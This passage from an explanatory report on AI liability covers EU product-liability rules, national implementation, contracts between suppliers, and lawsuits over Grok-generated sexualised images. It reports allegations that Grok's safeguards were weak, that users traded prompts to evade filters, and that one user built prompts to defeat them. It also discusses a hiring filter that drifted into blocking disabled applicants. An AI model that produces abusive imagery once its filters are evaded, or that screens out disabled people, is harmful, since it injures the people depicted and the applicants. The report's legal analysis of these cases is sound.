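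Companies also have good reason to keep records for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The overall limit is ten years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A company that deleted its logs after six months might be unable to rebut a presumption two years later.

### National laws and the withdrawn directive

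The EU directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by December 9. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed a law, on October 8, and the government published it on October 27. Austria's ministry of justice consulted on a draft until November 12, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament by December 4. Where a country is late, people injured by new products may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

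National laws will also differ where the directive allows it. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the development-risk defence, including Germany, but Finland's draft omits it. The chatbot's maker could therefore raise the defence in Germany but not in Finland. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for the excessive-difficulty presumption, though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this.

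In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to ease the burden of proof for people whose claims depend on proving fault. The Commission said it would help, for example, in cases of discrimination by AI recruitment software. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. That is incomplete, because fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, not to the people harmed.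 The Product Liability Directive already provides much of what the Socialists and Greens want. The main gap is the harms that directive leaves out, such as discrimination and lost money.

### The Grok lawsuits

Two US states, Virginia and Oregon, are using consumer protection law against several of Elon Musk's companies over their safeguards. On November 23, 2026, they sued companies including X, SpaceX and the former xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), over sexualised images made with Grok, as Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*. No court has made findings in either case, so the states' claims about the companies' conduct are so far only allegations.

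According to Virginia's complaint, Grok let all users generate and edit images in December 2025 without safeguards that most major developers use. Virginia alleges that the published system prompt told Grok to "assume good intent", stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage, and put few restrictions on sexual content. After a public outcry in January, the company stopped non-paying users from making or editing images. Virginia argues that this only made the abuse profitable.

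Virginia also alleges that X made false or misleading statements in January about changes meant to stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. According to the complaint, users could still do this through a separate app and website, and the companies were slow to respond when users openly traded prompts that got around the remaining limits.

In a statement reported by Rankin, SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. The company blamed "bad actors" for the misuse and said it had quickly strengthened its safeguards in response. It said it also takes action against such users and notifies the police.

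To decide the claim about misleading statements, a court would need to compare records of the safeguards running in January on X, in the app and on the website with what the company announced. The published prompt is useful evidence, but the company could dispute whether it was the prompt in use, as Willison's search of xAI's published prompts in July 2025 suggests. Dated copies of each configuration would help settle that dispute.

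Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, the surrender of any profits from the violations and an order against further ones. Oregon makes a similar request. Virginia's total would depend on how the court counts violations, since 1,000 would come to $2.5 million and a million would come to $2.5 billion.

xAI had earlier put the responsibility on a user. On July 14 it sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over what its own system produced. The man had been arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, and the company says that he designed prompts to defeat its safeguards. It wants damages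 and a permanent court order against him. These too are allegations.

A user can be responsible for deliberately getting around a filter, and the company can also be responsible if the filter was too weak or the company misdescribed it to the public. A judgment against the man would therefore establish little about whether Grok's safeguards were adequate. xAI also faces a claim in London's High Court that tests whether a developer is legally responsible for what its users make.

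### What contracts can and cannot do

Terms of service bind only the people who accept them. xAI can enforce its terms against a user, but someone whose face appears in a fake image may never have used Grok or agreed to those terms.

The Product Liability Directive goes further and stops a manufacturer from using a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person. National laws cannot limit or exclude that liability either, for example by capping the amount. If the recovery chatbot's terms said patients used it at their own risk, the patient with the blood clot could still claim in full.

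Contracts have more effect on harm the directive does not cover. The directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer. A customer would have to challenge a contract term like this under other law.

Companies can also agree among themselves who ultimately bears the cost. Suppose the patient's damages come to €100,000, and the defect was in a filter that the chatbot's maker bought from a guardrail supplier. The patient can claim the whole amount from either company, because both are liable for a defective component. If the chatbot's maker pays and its contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of €12,000, the maker bears the other €88,000. If the supplier is insolvent, the maker may bear the full €100,000.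 The patient receives €100,000 in either case, as long as one of the companies can pay.

The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the product's design or from the maker's instructions, for example an order to cut referrals to nurses by half. The directive also lets a small software supplier and its customer agree in advance that the customer will not try to recover the money from the supplier. The patient can still sue the supplier directly. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany and Slovakia left the waiver provision out of their draft laws, and that the German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already covers the point.

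Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts say who is responsible for safety updates and give them access to the information they would need to defend against a claim. For example, if only the supplier has the old filter, the company that sold the chatbot may be unable to show that the filter was not defective.

Public duties work similarly. The software company in the hiring case can pay its guardrail supplier to keep logs and write incident reports, and can demand compensation if the supplier does this badly. But the company remains the provider under the AI Act, so a regulator can still hold it to the provider's duties.

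### Who answers for the disability blocks

The harm to the rejected applicants falls under discrimination law and generally not under product liability. According to the preamble to the European Union's directive, harms such as discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. An applicant who became clinically depressed after the rejection might have a claim for psychological injury, but would have to show that the service was less safe than people can expect and that this caused the illness.

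The applicants' main claim is against the employer. The EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 forbids disability discrimination in recruitment. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. If applications passed as soon as someone deleted the mention of a disability, that would be strong evidence for the applicant. Blaming the software would probably not succeed as a defence, since the employer chose to use the service to select its staff. Whether the applicants can also sue the software company or the supplier depends on national law.

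The employer therefore faces claims first, although it had less control over the update than the companies that sold and maintained the filter. This is fair to the applicants, who dealt only with the employer and may never learn who made the filter. But the employer is treated fairly only if its contract lets it recover the cost from the software company, and the software company can in turn recover it from the supplier.

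The table sets out each party's position. The documentation duties come from the AI Act.

| Party | What it decided | What it could foresee | What it could stop | What it must document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (developer of the model) | To sell a general-purpose model | That customers might use it in hiring, but not what another company's filter would learn | Changes to its own model and classifiers | The model, for regulators and for companies that build on it; already in force for new models |
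| Guardrail supplier | How the filter learns and which tests a new version must pass | That the filter could generalise too far from accurate reports | Any update, and it could restore the old filter | The information that its written agreement with the software company requires; from December 2027 |
| Software company (provider of the service) | To sell a service with a self-updating filter and accept the updates automatically | That a filter looking for health details could begin to exclude disabled people | Use of the filter in its service, and the updates themselves if its contract allows | The system, its planned changes, its logs and any serious incidents; from December 2027 |
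| Employer (deployer) | To let the service influence whom it interviews | That automated screening can disadvantage disabled people, but not this update unless somebody told it | Its own reliance on the service, for example by having staff read blocked applications | The logs it controls; from December 2027 |
| Recruiters (users) | To report health details that the filter had missed | Very little, since their reports were accurate | Nothing in the filter, though they could question a sudden rise in blocks | Nothing in their own right |
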